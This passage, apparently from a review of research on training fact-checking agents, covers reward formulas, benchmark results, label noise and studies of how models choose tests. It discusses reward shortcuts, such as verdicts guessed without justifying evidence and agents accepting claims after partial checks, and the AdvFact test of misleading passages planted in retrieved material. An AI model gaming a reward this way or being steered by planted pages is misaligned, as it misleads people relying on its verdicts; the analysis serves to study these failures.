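2. From then on, it proposes a step, and GPT-5.1 reviews the proposal before anything runs. GPT-5.1 sees the claim, the previous step, its result and the proposal, but not the correct verdict.
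3. GPT-5.1 keeps the step or changes it, for example by replacing a vague query. If the search model tries to stop too early, GPT-5.1 corrects the reasoning and asks for a new decision, but it doesn't supply a verdict.
4. At the end, a program keeps the run only if its verdict matches the human label, its format is valid, and it contains more than three tool calls.

Correcting a step before it runs changes what the model sees next, which editing a finished transcript can't do. This procedure yielded 4,361 runs for Qwen3-8B to imitate. Wang and colleagues compared the corrected runs with uncorrected ones from the same search model. Correction raised accuracy by 0.4 points on AVeriTeC, a set of real claims from fact-checking organisations, and by about 6 points on SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

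The supervisor works without labels, but the final selection depends on them, so even a careful run doesn't become an example if its verdict differs from the fact-checkers'.

### One claim through the reward

Reinforcement learning then concentrates on harder claims. The imitation-trained model tries each claim three times, and a program removes the claims it gets right every time. For each remaining claim, the model makes eight runs, and each run receives the reward

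*R* = *R*_outcome + *ω* · *R*_tool + *R*_format.

*R*_outcome is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. *R*_format is 0.05 if the output is well formed. *R*_tool is at most 0.15, and its weight *ω* favours economical searches. Let *t* be the number of tool calls in a run, and *t*_min the smallest number among the correct runs with more than three calls. If no such run exists, or if *t* is 3 or less, *ω* is 0. Otherwise,

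*ω* = min{1, 2^(−⌊(*t* − *t*_min)/2⌋)},

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The weight therefore halves with every two calls beyond *t*_min.

In an invented example run, the claim is "Nozick's account of knowledge first appeared in 1988", dated 1 March 2026, and its label is "refuted".

1. The model searches for the chapter's title. The filter drops a library record because it has no date, and a course page from 2019 lists the chapter under the 1988 anthology.
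2. The model could answer "supported" here. Instead, it visits the course page to find out whether the chapter was new in 1988, and the summary calls it an excerpt from a longer book.
3. It searches for the book and finds *Philosophical Explanations*, 1981.
4. It visits a dated review of the book to ask whether the account of knowledge is in it, and the summary confirms that it is.
5. It answers "refuted".

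Suppose the other seven runs have the results shown in the table, and *R*_tool is always 0.15. The *advantage* of a run is the difference between its reward and the average of the eight rewards, divided by their standard deviation. Lin and colleagues give this formula as the core of *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the training algorithm OpenFC builds on. The update makes the steps of runs with positive advantages more likely and the steps of the other runs less likely.

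| Run | Calls | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run above, correct | 4 | 1 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 1.20 | +1.46 |
| Correct after a longer search | 8 | 1 + 0.0375 + 0.05 = 1.0875 | +1.23 |
| Correct after a quick search | 2 | 1 + 0 + 0.05 = 1.05 | +1.16 |
| Wrong after a fairly long search | 5 | 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Four runs that stop at the anthology, wrong | 2 | 0 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.05 | −0.83 each |

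As the formula is written, a wrong run can earn the tool bonus if another run in its group was correct. This does little harm, because the bonus is much smaller than the reward for a correct verdict.

The quick correct run is a bigger problem. If the model guessed "refuted" after two unhelpful searches, it still gets most of the reward that the careful run gets, because the reward depends on whether the verdict matches the label, not on whether the evidence justified it. Lucky guesses should average out over thousands of claims, but a habit that works on most of the training claims, such as distrusting a certain kind of claim, would not.

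OpenFC also leaves a tool call out of the update if a website is down or a search times out, so the model doesn't learn to avoid a sensible action because of a network failure. It multiplies the advantages by 1.2 for claims labelled "conflicting evidence" and by 1.5 for claims labelled "not enough information".

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks

OpenFC averaged 70.39% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 53.43% for DEFAME and 49.74% for ClaimCheck, two other fact-checking systems. (This ClaimCheck is unrelated to the claimcheck tool for formal statements.) DEFAME picks its tools and sources as it goes, and ClaimCheck combines components designed for small language models. Both ran on GPT-5.1 and used their own procedures for fetching pages, so many things besides training could explain the gap.

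OpenFC trained on claims from AVeriTeC, SciFact and QuanTemp++ (claims about numbers and dates), three of the six benchmarks. The other three were ClaimPlus (recent claims on many topics), Climate-FEVER and HealthFC. The table's last two columns are averages calculated from the published results.

| System | All six | Three with training data | Three without |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFC | 70.4% | 84.1% | 56.7% |
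| Qwen3-8B, same tools, no fact-checking training | 50.6% | 58.8% | 42.4% |
| MiroThink-30B, same tools | 60.5% | 71.3% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with its provider's search | 65.0% | 73.8% | 56.1% |
| DEFAME | 53.4% | 58.3% | 48.5% |
| ClaimCheck | 49.7% | 51.4% | 48.1% |

The fairest comparison is with Qwen3-8B before training, because the model, prompt, tools and call limit are the same. Training added about 25 points on the familiar benchmarks and 14 on the unfamiliar ones. The gain on the unfamiliar benchmarks is good evidence that the model learned something general about checking claims.

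OpenFC's lead over GPT-5.4 comes almost entirely from the familiar benchmarks. On the others, the two perform about equally, which is still impressive given how small OpenFC is. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage, because the blocklist covered the shared tools but not its provider's search.

Some of the gain on familiar benchmarks probably comes from learning how their annotators use the labels. On QuanTemp++, reinforcement learning raised the share of "conflicting" claims that OpenFC recognised from 24% to 68%. On ClaimPlus the share fell from 26% to 18%, and on Climate-FEVER from 16% to 12%. The scoring programs merge several human labels into "conflicting", including "misleading" from ClaimPlus and "disputed" from Climate-FEVER. A misleading claim may be literally true but leave out something important, in which case the sources needn't conflict.

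The details of the reward matter too. When Wang and colleagues trained the model with plain GRPO, without the tool bonus or the label weights, it was more accurate than the imitation-trained model on all three familiar benchmarks, but accuracy on ClaimPlus fell from 62.50% to 52.50%. Adding the label weights alone raised ClaimPlus accuracy to 58.75%, adding the tool bonus alone raised it to 60.00%, and adding both raised it to 65.63%. ClaimPlus has only 160 claims, so the drop amounts to 16 claims, and the full method beats imitation by five. Each configuration ran only once. The drop with the plain reward looks real, but a gain of five claims is weak evidence that reinforcement learning improved accuracy on ClaimPlus.

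### Why "not enough information" is hard to learn

A model can find a web page showing that a claim is false, but it will rarely find one showing that evidence for or against the claim is missing. It has to infer this from its own unsuccessful searches. The right verdict on the same claim may be "not enough information" after three searches and "refuted" after ten.

The outcome reward for "not enough information" also depends on whether it matches the label, as with any other verdict. Suppose that, given the evidence the model has found, the label is 50% likely to be "refuted", 30% likely to be "not enough information" and 20% likely to be "supported". Answering "refuted" earns an average outcome reward of 0.5, while answering "not enough information" earns 0.3. So the model does best by answering "refuted", even though it would be wrong half the time. The "not enough information" label is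 also rare, appearing in only 282 of the 4,361 runs used for imitation.

Reinforcement learning gets little training signal from verdicts that the model rarely gives. Suppose the model answers "not enough information" in 5% of its runs on claims for which that is the correct verdict. In about 66% of groups of eight runs (0.95⁸), no run gives that answer, so none earns the outcome reward. A weight of 1.5 can't help in those groups, because it only enlarges differences that already exist. It can help in the remaining groups, and Wang and colleagues found that the training signal for this verdict stayed active with the weights and fell almost to zero without them.

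During reinforcement learning, the share of such claims that the model recognised fell slightly on AVeriTeC, from 12.66% to 11.43%, and from 11.25% to 5.70% on Climate-FEVER. It rose from 24% to 54% on ClaimPlus and from 26% to 40% on HealthFC. When the model gave this verdict on AVeriTeC, it was right 57% of the time after reinforcement learning, compared with 9% before.

Some of the misses may not be the model's fault, because the label depends on where the annotators looked. Climate-FEVER supplies five pieces of evidence from Wikipedia for each claim, and a web search may find the answer elsewhere. Wang and colleagues excluded the corresponding SciFact claims for this reason. The date filter can cause the opposite problem. Professional fact-checkers work after a claim has appeared, so they may use a document released a week later, which the filter removes. The correct verdict on the remaining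 evidence would then be "not enough information", but the label would be "refuted" and the model would get no credit.

### Rewarding more than the verdict

A reward for the verdict alone doesn't show which step of a failed run was wrong. *From Verdict to Process* (Yang, He and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ProFact, a three-stage agent that gets a reward at every stage.

1. The agent writes up to five questions about the claim. The reward measures how closely they match the questions that human annotators wrote.
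2. It searches a fixed store of documents and answers each question. The reward compares the questions and answers together with the annotators' own.
3. It gives a verdict, which earns 1 if it matches the label.

The comparison uses METEOR, a measure of how much the wording of two texts overlaps. If *X* is the agent's set of texts and *Y* the annotators', the reward is

Match(*X*, *Y*) = (1/|*Y*|) · max Σ METEOR(*x*, *y*),

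where the maximum is over all ways of pairing the agent's texts with the annotators', using each text at most once. If the annotators wrote two questions and the best pairing gives overlaps of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward is 0.5.

Yang and colleagues tested the agent on AVeriTeC's development set. The benchmark's score counts a verdict only if it is correct and the evidence resembles the annotators' closely enough. With Qwen2.5-7B, the agent scored 31.00% when trained with the verdict reward alone and 48.00% with all three rewards. Part of this gain is unsurprising, since training also rewarded resemblance to the annotators' evidence. Plain accuracy is better evidence that the extra rewards helped, and it rose from 62.80% to 70.20%. In the other three models tested, it rose by 3.6 to 6.1 points.

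Word overlap is a crude measure of evidence quality. "The argument first appeared in 1988" and "The argument first appeared in 1981" contradict each other but differ by only one word. A useful question that no annotator thought of may also score lower than an unhelpful one that resembles an annotator's question.

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, reward the choice of evidence instead of its wording. Their agent may search a fixed collection of texts up to three times. It then gives a label and lists the passages that support it. The total reward is

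*R* = *R*_label · *w* + *R*_evidence + *R*_format.

A correct label earns 2 and a correct format earns 1. *R*_evidence is the number of passages that appear in both the agent's list and the annotators' list, divided by the number that appear in either. The weight *w* is 1 if the agent found all the annotators' passages, 0.5 if it found more than half, and 0 otherwise. For claims labelled "not enough information", *w* is always 1.

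Suppose a claim's correct label is "support" and the annotators chose passages *a* and *b*. An agent that gives the right label and lists *a*, *b* and *c* earns 2 + 2/3 + 1, or about 3.67. If it lists only *a* and *c*, it has found exactly half of the annotators' passages, so *w* is 0, the right label adds nothing, and the total is 1/3 + 1, or about 1.33.

Lucky guesses therefore earn much less reward than in OpenFC. The weight also encourages an agent that has found none of the right passages to answer "not enough information", the only label that can still earn a reward. Even a correct guess of "support" or "refute" would earn no label reward. The training set was also more balanced than AVeriTeC. After training, Qwen2.5-3B improved on "not enough information" claims in all four benchmarks that use the label, from 42% to 67% in one.

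On FEVER, the older fact-checking benchmark, training raised this model's joint accuracy from 19.00% to 49.11%. Joint accuracy requires the correct label and exactly the right passages. If extra passages are allowed, accuracy rose from 47.22% to 55.89%, and for the label alone it rose from 62.78% to 69.56%. Most of the gain in joint accuracy therefore came from no longer citing irrelevant passages. This helps readers check the verdict, but the model's ability to tell true claims from false ones improved less than its joint accuracy did.

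He and colleagues also tested whether the agent needs to practise searching. A version trained with the same reward on evidence supplied in advance reached a joint accuracy of 30.11% on FEVER. A version that imitated GPT-4o reached 19.89%, hardly better than no training. Without the weight *w*, the share of runs in which the Qwen model found all the annotators' passages fell sharply after about 60 training steps. He and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortcut, such as accepting a claim after checking only part of it.

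### What stays fixed

A learned verifier is only partly learned. In OpenFC, people chose the two tools, the page summariser, the date filter, the blocklist, the call limit, the four verdicts and the reward formula, and training changed none of them. The policy can't learn that undated library records are often reliable, because the date filter removes those records. If the summariser leaves out the words "abridged from", the policy may never detect that a chapter is a reprint.

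A program computes the reward by a simple, fixed procedure, comparing the agent's verdict with a stored label. All the knowledge about which claims are true comes from the people who wrote the labels. AVeriTeC took its 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, and medical experts gave the verdicts in HealthFC.

OpenFC's weights are fixed when training ends. It can adapt its next search to the last result, but a mistaken verdict doesn't change how it checks later claims. To correct a recurring error, somebody has to notice it, label new claims and train the model again. By Sutton's principle, such a system can't maintain its own method of checking, even though it can check individual claims itself.

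Relying on human fact-checkers can be useful because they can telephone a ministry or ask for an unpublished document, and their labels reflect some of what they learn. An agent trained on those labels may learn which kinds of evidence tend to agree with the results of such inquiries, even though it can't make the inquiries itself.

### Agreement with fact-checkers and truth

Professional verdicts are good evidence of truth, but some are wrong. Xie and colleagues examined 135 claims on which FIRE disagreed with the label and concluded that the label was wrong in 11. One dataset, for example, had labeled as false the claim that choosing local, seasonal food can reduce transport emissions. Another 20 claims were unclear or subjective, and 15 concerned matters on which opinions differ. The count leaves out any claims on which FIRE and the label made the same mistake, because the test scored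 those as correct.

Some datasets also confuse "refuted" with "not enough information". He et al. cite a claim that Honda Racing is an annual event, paired with evidence only that the Honda Winner is a motorcycle, which neither supports nor refutes the claim. They used GPT-4o to filter their data, keeping only the examples where it agreed with the human label and evidence, about 70% of them. This removes many bad labels, but it may also remove hard claims that people labeled correctly and GPT-4o got wrong.

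Errors in the labels make a model's true accuracy uncertain. OpenFC agreed with 75.4% of the labels on AVeriTeC. If 5% of the labels were wrong, its true accuracy could range from 70.4%, if it agreed with every wrong label, to 80.4%, if it gave the right verdict on all of those claims. Testing on more claims with the same kind of labels wouldn't narrow this range. When the errors follow a pattern, training tends to push a model towards the lower end because it rewards the model for repeating them.

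Fact-checkers also often choose doubtful claims to check. About 57% of AVeriTeC's training claims are labeled "refuted". False claims are much rarer in ordinary answers from language models, and Xie and colleagues cite an estimate of 5% to 10% for two older models. On AVeriTeC, OpenFC correctly labeled 74.59% of the supported claims. If that rate held for 1,000 ordinary claims, 900 of them true, OpenFC would fail to label about 229 of the true claims "supported".

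Even perfect agreement with the labels in a test set would not show that an agent tracks the truth in Nozick's sense. An agent that had learned to distrust dramatic claims about vaccines might match nearly every vaccine label, because most such claims that reach fact-checkers are false, but it would still reject a dramatic claim that was true.

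## Choosing tests that can prove a claim wrong

To tell true claims from false ones, a verifier needs observations that would turn out differently if the claim were false, and it has to respond to them. An agent that rejects every dramatic claim about vaccines could search for hours without changing its verdict. *Exploration* here means choosing observations for what they would reveal. A verifier that opens pages because they are easy to find, or because they will probably support its current verdict, is gathering evidence but not exploring.

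### Expected information gain

A verifier can compare tests before running them. Suppose it considers several hypotheses and gives each a probability *p*(*f*). Its uncertainty is the entropy

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*f*) log₂ *p*(*f*),

which is 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses and 0 once one of them is certain. If a test *x* can have several results *y*, its *expected information gain* is

*G*(*x*) = *H*(*p*) − Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) · *H*(*p* after *y*).

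The sum is the uncertainty that remains on average after the test.

Suppose a checker thinks Nozick's chapter is equally likely to have been new in 1988 or reprinted in the anthology. The checker can look up the anthology's date, or open the chapter and look for a note of earlier publication. Suppose also that 90% of reprints carry such a note and new chapters never do.

| Test | Result that fits "new in 1988" | Chance of that result | Belief in "new" afterwards | Expected gain |
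|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the anthology's date | 1988 | 100% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Open the chapter | No note | 55% | 91% | 0.76 bits |

The lookup returns 1988 either way, so it provides no information. Opening the chapter has a 45% chance of refuting the claim. If there is no note, the belief rises to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, which leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty. On average, 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 bits remain, so opening the chapter gains 0.76 bits.

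The formula requires a full list of hypotheses and the probability of each result under each hypothesis. Nobody has these for most claims on the web, so researchers usually study exploration in small artificial problems.

### Tests inside and outside a hypothesis

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was "any increasing numbers". Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will get a yes, but that triple fits both rules. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is wrong, because that triple fits only the hidden rule.

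*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) builds on a later analysis by Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, who showed that confirming tests aren't always a mistake. If the hypothesis is narrower than the true rule, as in Wason's task, only a triple outside the hypothesis can refute it. But if someone suspects "any increasing numbers" and the rule is "even numbers going up by two", then testing 1, 2, 3 refutes the hypothesis, because the triple fits the hypothesis but breaks the rule.

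One benchmark asks models to find a hidden rule about categories instead of numbers. A model might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, and must work out that the rule is "animals", not "vertebrates". It states its current hypothesis before each test. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of 100 games within 20 turns. Models that ran a larger share of confirming tests solved fewer games (rank correlation −0.78), and this relation also held across individual games after adjusting for differences between models. However, the starting items were chosen to suggest too narrow a rule, so the benchmark favours disconfirming tests by design.

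*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the habit helps. One prompt told models to pick a property of the last triple and try a triple with the opposite property. Another told them to look for two complementary rules at once. The paper reports that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but these figures match only the six of eleven configurations in which the model reasons at length before answering. In the other five, the published results average 19% without either prompt, 25% with the first and 13% with the second.

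Success depends on more than the share of disconfirming tests a model runs. Three Qwen3 models solved more games with extended reasoning switched on, even though that share fell.

Models can be trained to choose tests that could prove a claim wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on the models' own responses to the first prompt in number games. Both then did better even when they weren't given the prompt, including on a different puzzle about objects and a machine. On that puzzle, however, prompting the models directly worked better than the training.

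### Which objects switch on the machine

In this puzzle from developmental psychology, a machine lights up when certain objects, called *blickets*, are on it, and the subject has to find the blickets by experiment. One blicket is enough under the "any" rule, while the "all" rule requires every blicket to be on the machine at once. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) treats the belief that objects must combine as a higher-level hypothesis than any belief about particular objects, because it limits which of those beliefs are worth testing. If there are two blickets and the "all" rule applies, someone who assumes the "any" rule and tries objects one at a time will never see the machine light up, and may conclude that there are no blickets.

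With four objects, there are 15 possible sets of blickets and two rules, which makes 30 hypotheses. If all are equally likely, a single object lights the machine under 9 of them, so testing one gives 0.88 bits of information. A pair lights it under 15, so testing a pair gives 1 bit, the most possible from a test with two outcomes. Starting with single objects is natural but slightly less informative than starting with a pair.

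*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns the puzzle into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. At each step the model puts one object on the machine or takes one off, and the game shows whether the light is on. After at most 32 steps, the model must label each object as a blicket or not. For comparison, a program always makes the move with the highest expected information gain.

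All the models did worse with eight objects than with four, and they did systematically worse under the "all" rule. The program found the blickets every time under both rules, in a similar number of steps. The models seem to have explored poorly and also drawn wrong conclusions from good evidence. They improved under the "all" rule when they received the program's observations instead of making their own, but all except DeepSeek's reasoning model still fell well short of perfect accuracy.

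Human adults share the bias. In a version with ambiguous evidence, most models, like adults, leaned towards the "any" rule even after seeing hints of the other rule, while four-year-olds followed the hints. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that models pick up the bias from text written by adults, but they did not test this.

Their remedy makes the model consider unlikely hypotheses explicitly.

1. The model writes many different hypotheses as short Python functions, such as "the light is on if objects 0 and 7 are both on the machine". A program discards duplicates.
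2. Every remaining hypothesis gets the same weight, however far-fetched it seems to the model.
3. The model chooses an action that should eliminate as many hypotheses as possible.
4. The program runs each function on the observations so far and removes those that give a wrong answer. Then the model acts again.

When the agent started with more hypotheses, up to 96, it explored better and the gap between the two rules disappeared. Here, too, a learned model proposes hypotheses and a fixed program checks them. This works here because the program can test every hypothesis exactly, which it couldn't do for a claim like "the minister misled parliament".

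### Adults and newer models

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave a four-object version to 306 adults and six models. One group of 102 adults chose their own tests. The table counts a trial as solved only if the subject found both the right objects and the right rule. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Subject | Solved, "any" rule | Solved, "all" rule | Average tests in solved "all" trials |
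|---|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) | 12.0 |

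Samiei and colleagues conclude that some models approach human accuracy but often explore less efficiently. That seems fair for most of the models but too harsh for GPT-5, which solved more "all" trials than the average adult and used slightly fewer tests. GPT-5 does look inefficient next to the "top humans", who needed 8.5 tests, but Samiei and colleagues selected these people for their perfect accuracy, and there were only six under each rule. The model results are also less certain than 24 trials suggest, because each result comes from six arrangements of blickets repeated four times.

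Using fewer tests isn't necessarily better. o4-mini and DeepSeek-reasoner used the fewest in the trials they solved, but they failed most of the others. Adults under the "all" rule averaged 9.6 tests overall and 11.2 when they succeeded, which implies that those who failed stopped after about six.

Samiei and colleagues attribute the extra tests to the greater ambiguity of the "all" rule, but the two rules are logically symmetric. Under the "any" rule, an object is a blicket if the light comes on when it is the only object on the machine, and under the "all" rule, it is one if the light goes out when it is the only object missing. The "all" rule is harder mainly for subjects who start with an empty machine and add objects, as most people would.

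Choosing the tests also helped people interpret the results. Each adult in a second group watched the tests of someone in the first group, so both had the same evidence. Under the "all" rule, 45% of the second group identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% succeeded. It is unclear whether models benefit in the same way, since GX-Chen and colleagues found that weaker explorers did better with a good explorer's data.

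Longer reasoning may not fix poor choices of evidence. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, a study presented in 2026, used a task that separates choosing evidence from drawing conclusions. Longer reasoning greatly improved the conclusions but only modestly improved the choice of evidence.

### Predictable changes of mind

Most questions have no machine that lights up, but a different test can still detect a biased reasoner without knowing the right answers. It relies on the fact that a rational reasoner can't predict which way its belief will move. If it expected the evidence to make it more confident, it should already be more confident. In the example of Nozick's chapter, belief in "new in 1988" starts at 0.50. It falls to 0 with probability 0.45 and rises to 0.91 with probability 0.55, so on average it stays at 0.50. If *b* is the initial belief and Δ*b* the change, then

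E[Δ*b* | *b*] = 0.

Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test it by fitting a straight line to many pairs of initial belief and change:

Δ*b* = *M* · *b* + constant + error.

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. A positive score means beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low. With *M* = 0.10, the average change per reasoning step is 0.05 higher for a belief that starts at 0.8 than for one that starts at 0.3.

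The study tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated the belief expressed at each step. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, no score differed significantly from zero.

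Telling a model to be critical of its first opinion hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction, and 0.082 when the model was told to argue only for its existing belief. Jhaveri and colleagues' prompts did more for models that reason at length, perhaps because they specified a kind of test to run instead of a general attitude to adopt. The tasks and most of the models differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

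In forecasting, higher scores went with lower accuracy, and at a score of about 0.04 the forecasts were worse than always answering 50%. He et al. found no such link for paper decisions, and suggest that the decisions are too noisy to serve as ground truth.

A positive score doesn't prove bias, because the test assumes that the initial beliefs are well calibrated. Suppose an underconfident model assigns 0.7 to claims that are true 90% of the time and 0.3 to claims that are true 10% of the time. If it then works out the truth in every case, its high beliefs will rise by 0.2 on average and its low ones will fall by 0.2. The score would be +1 even though the reasoning was flawless. A score of zero doesn't prove good reasoning either, since a model that never changes its beliefs also gets zero. The link with poor forecasts suggests real bias, at least in forecasting.

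The study covers reasoning without searching for evidence, and its models are now old. DeepSeek R1, the only one trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, was significantly less entrenched than the others.

### A separate action for counter-evidence

Designers can also build a verifier that searches for evidence against a claim. *ToE* (Tree of Evidence; Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to fact-checking.

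1. A small trained network picks one of eight actions. Six search a particular kind of source, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers or fact-checking sites. One searches for evidence against the claim, and one stops the search.
2. A language model writes the query, reads the results and marks each document as supporting, refuting or neutral.
3. Another network estimates the claim's *veracity* *v* (how likely it is to be true) and the *reliability* *r* of that estimate, both from 0 to 1.
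4. If *r* is too low, a language model splits the claim into two to four smaller claims. The system checks these in the same way and combines the scores.

OpenFC rewards a whole run for matching a human label, but ToE rewards each search:

*R* = Δ*r* + 0.5 · |Δ*v*| + *B* − 0.01.

*B* is the total of the bonuses for new documents, authoritative sources and high reliability, and 0.01 is the penalty for a search. The formula rewards evidence against the claim as much as evidence for it, because it takes the absolute value of Δ*v*. Suppose a search raises *r* from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers *v* from 0.7 to 0.4. The reward before bonuses is 0.2 + 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.34, the same as if *v* had risen from 0.7 to 1.

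This reward approximates information gain, and Wang and colleagues bound the error. If *r* is always within ε of its ideal value, the change in *r* differs from the true gain by at most 2ε per search. To derive this, they treat the ideal change in reliability as equal to the information gained, although they introduce this only as an approximation. They also give no reason to expect ε to be small, and a misleading page that makes the network confident in a wrong verdict earns a high reward.

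The best evidence for the counter-evidence action is a test on what appear to be 30 claims, 12 of them true, 12 false and 6 uncertain. Removing the action lowered overall accuracy from 80.0% to 63.3% and accuracy on false claims from 75% to 50%. Removing any other group of sources also lowered overall accuracy, but not accuracy on false claims. We would expect this pattern if the action helps identify false claims, but the drop in accuracy on those claims amounts to only three claims.

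With DeepSeek-V3.2 as its language model, ToE beat every rival method on all four benchmarks, by 4 to 24 points. With the smaller gpt-oss-20b, it came second on two of them. Each trial used only 50 claims. ToE can also search PolitiFact, the source of the claims in two of the benchmarks, so it may sometimes have found the published verdict. OpenFC uses a blocklist to prevent this. Removing fact-checking sites and Wikipedia lowered ToE's score the most, to 56.6%.

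### What a retrieved page is worth

Searching for counter-evidence doesn't help much if the verifier weighs the evidence it finds incorrectly. The weight of a report depends on its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of getting that report if the claim is true divided by the probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's current odds by this ratio gives its new odds.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.30, so its odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. A supporting report appears with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so seeing the report multiplies the odds by 4. That raises them to about 1.71, a probability of 0.63. A second report changes the odds only to the extent that it adds information the first did not.

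| Second report | Its likelihood ratio, given the first | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8/0.2 = 4 | 0.87 |
| Copied half the time, otherwise independent | (0.5 + 0.4)/(0.5 + 0.1) = 1.5 | 0.72 |
| Always a copy | 1/1 = 1 | 0.63 |

A copy of a report appears whether the claim is true or false, so it doesn't change the probability that the claim is true. A verifier that mistook four copies of one report for four independent reports would raise that probability to 0.99.

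Dependence between sources also affects what to check next. After the first report, checking whether an independent source supports the claim has an expected information gain of 0.26 bits, while opening a known copy of that report adds nothing. A verifier that finds ten similar articles should therefore look for the document they all rely on, as the checker did when it traced Nozick's chapter to the earlier book.

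The same reasoning applies to outdated pages. A three-year-old page naming a company's chief executive would read the same whether or not that person has since left, so it does little to show whether they still hold the job. It shows who held the job then, but the verifier also needs information on how often such jobs change hands to estimate who holds it now. OpenFC's date filter doesn't address this, because it removes only pages that are too new.

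If someone would plant a page supporting a claim whether or not the claim was true, the page's likelihood ratio is 1, and finding it should not change the verifier's confidence. If people plant such pages mainly for false claims, the ratio is below 1, and finding one should lower the verifier's confidence. But the verifier can apply the right ratio only if it suspects that the page was planted, and whoever planted it has tried to make it look like ordinary reporting.

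Wang and colleagues tested this kind of deception with AdvFact, a set of 200 items made from 100 false political statements. Half are rewrites that make the statements more fluent and detailed. For the other half, the researchers added misleading passages to the material that a system retrieves.

| Method | AdvFact accuracy with DeepSeek-V3.2 | AdvFact accuracy with gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 16% | 8% |
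| STEEL, which searches the web in several rounds | 16% | 14% |
| Best rival method | 40% | 52% |
| ToE | 64% | 54% |

More searching evidently doesn't protect a system by itself, since STEEL did no better than the unaided model in one case and only slightly better in the other. ToE did much better but still missed 36% to 46% of the falsehoods. Every claim in AdvFact is false, so a program that answered "false" to everything would score 100%. The results therefore can't show whether a system recognises deception or is just prone to answering "false". Wang and colleagues also don't report results for the rewritten claims and the planted passages separately, so the effect of planted passages alone is unknown.

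AdvFact doesn't test copied or outdated pages. ToE marks whether a document is an original report or a republication, but doesn't pass this label to its evaluation network, which receives only stance, source type, relevance and credibility. The reward adds a bonus for each new document, up to four per search, and doesn't discount copies. The network also learned from a language model's scores, which depended partly on the amount of evidence and the agreement between sources. Copies increase both, so ToE may well become more confident with each copy of the same story.

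To assign a page a likelihood ratio of 4, even a verifier that handled dependence perfectly would need to know how often sources of that kind support true claims and how often they support false ones. The page alone doesn't provide those rates, so estimating them requires a record of past claims whose truth was established in another way.

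## What a verifier can learn from examples and feedback

How much a verifier can learn from a record of past claims depends on whether the record includes false claims as well as true ones. Reference works mostly list true claims, so they provide few false examples.

### Guessing a set from its members

In 1967 E. Mark Gold described learning as a game. A learner and an adversary both know a collection of sets, *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃, .... The adversary secretly picks one set, *K*, and shows its members one at a time. It can show them in any order and repeat them, but every member must appear eventually. After each member, the learner guesses which set the adversary picked. If all its guesses from some point on are *K*, the learner has identified *K* in the limit. A collection is *identifiable* if one learner can do this for every set in it, whatever order the adversary chooses.

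For example, let *Lᵢ* contain the multiples of *i*. A learner can guess the multiples of the smallest number seen so far. If the adversary shows 12, 24 and 6, the guesses are *L*₁₂, *L*₁₂ and *L*₆. The smallest member of *Lᵢ* is *i*, so the learner will eventually guess correctly and never change its guess afterwards. But it can't determine when that has happened, because a smaller number, such as 2, might still appear.

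Gold's counterexample consists of the sets {1, …, *n*} for every *n*, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. To make this concrete, let the number *i* stand for the claim "*i* milligrams of this drug is safe". Either there is a highest safe dose *n* or every dose is safe, and the learner sees only safe doses. The adversary can defeat any learner that identifies all the finite sets:

1. It shows 1 over and over until the learner guesses {1}, which must happen eventually because the true set could be {1}.
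2. It shows 2 over and over until the learner guesses {1, 2}.
3. It continues in the same way with 3, 4 and so on.

Every number appears eventually, so this is a fair presentation of the set of all numbers. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on that set.

Dana Angluin found the exact condition for identification from members alone in 1980. As Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, state it, every set *g* in the collection needs a finite *tell-tale* *T* ⊆ *g* such that no set *f* in the collection satisfies

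*T* ⊆ *f* ⊊ *g*.

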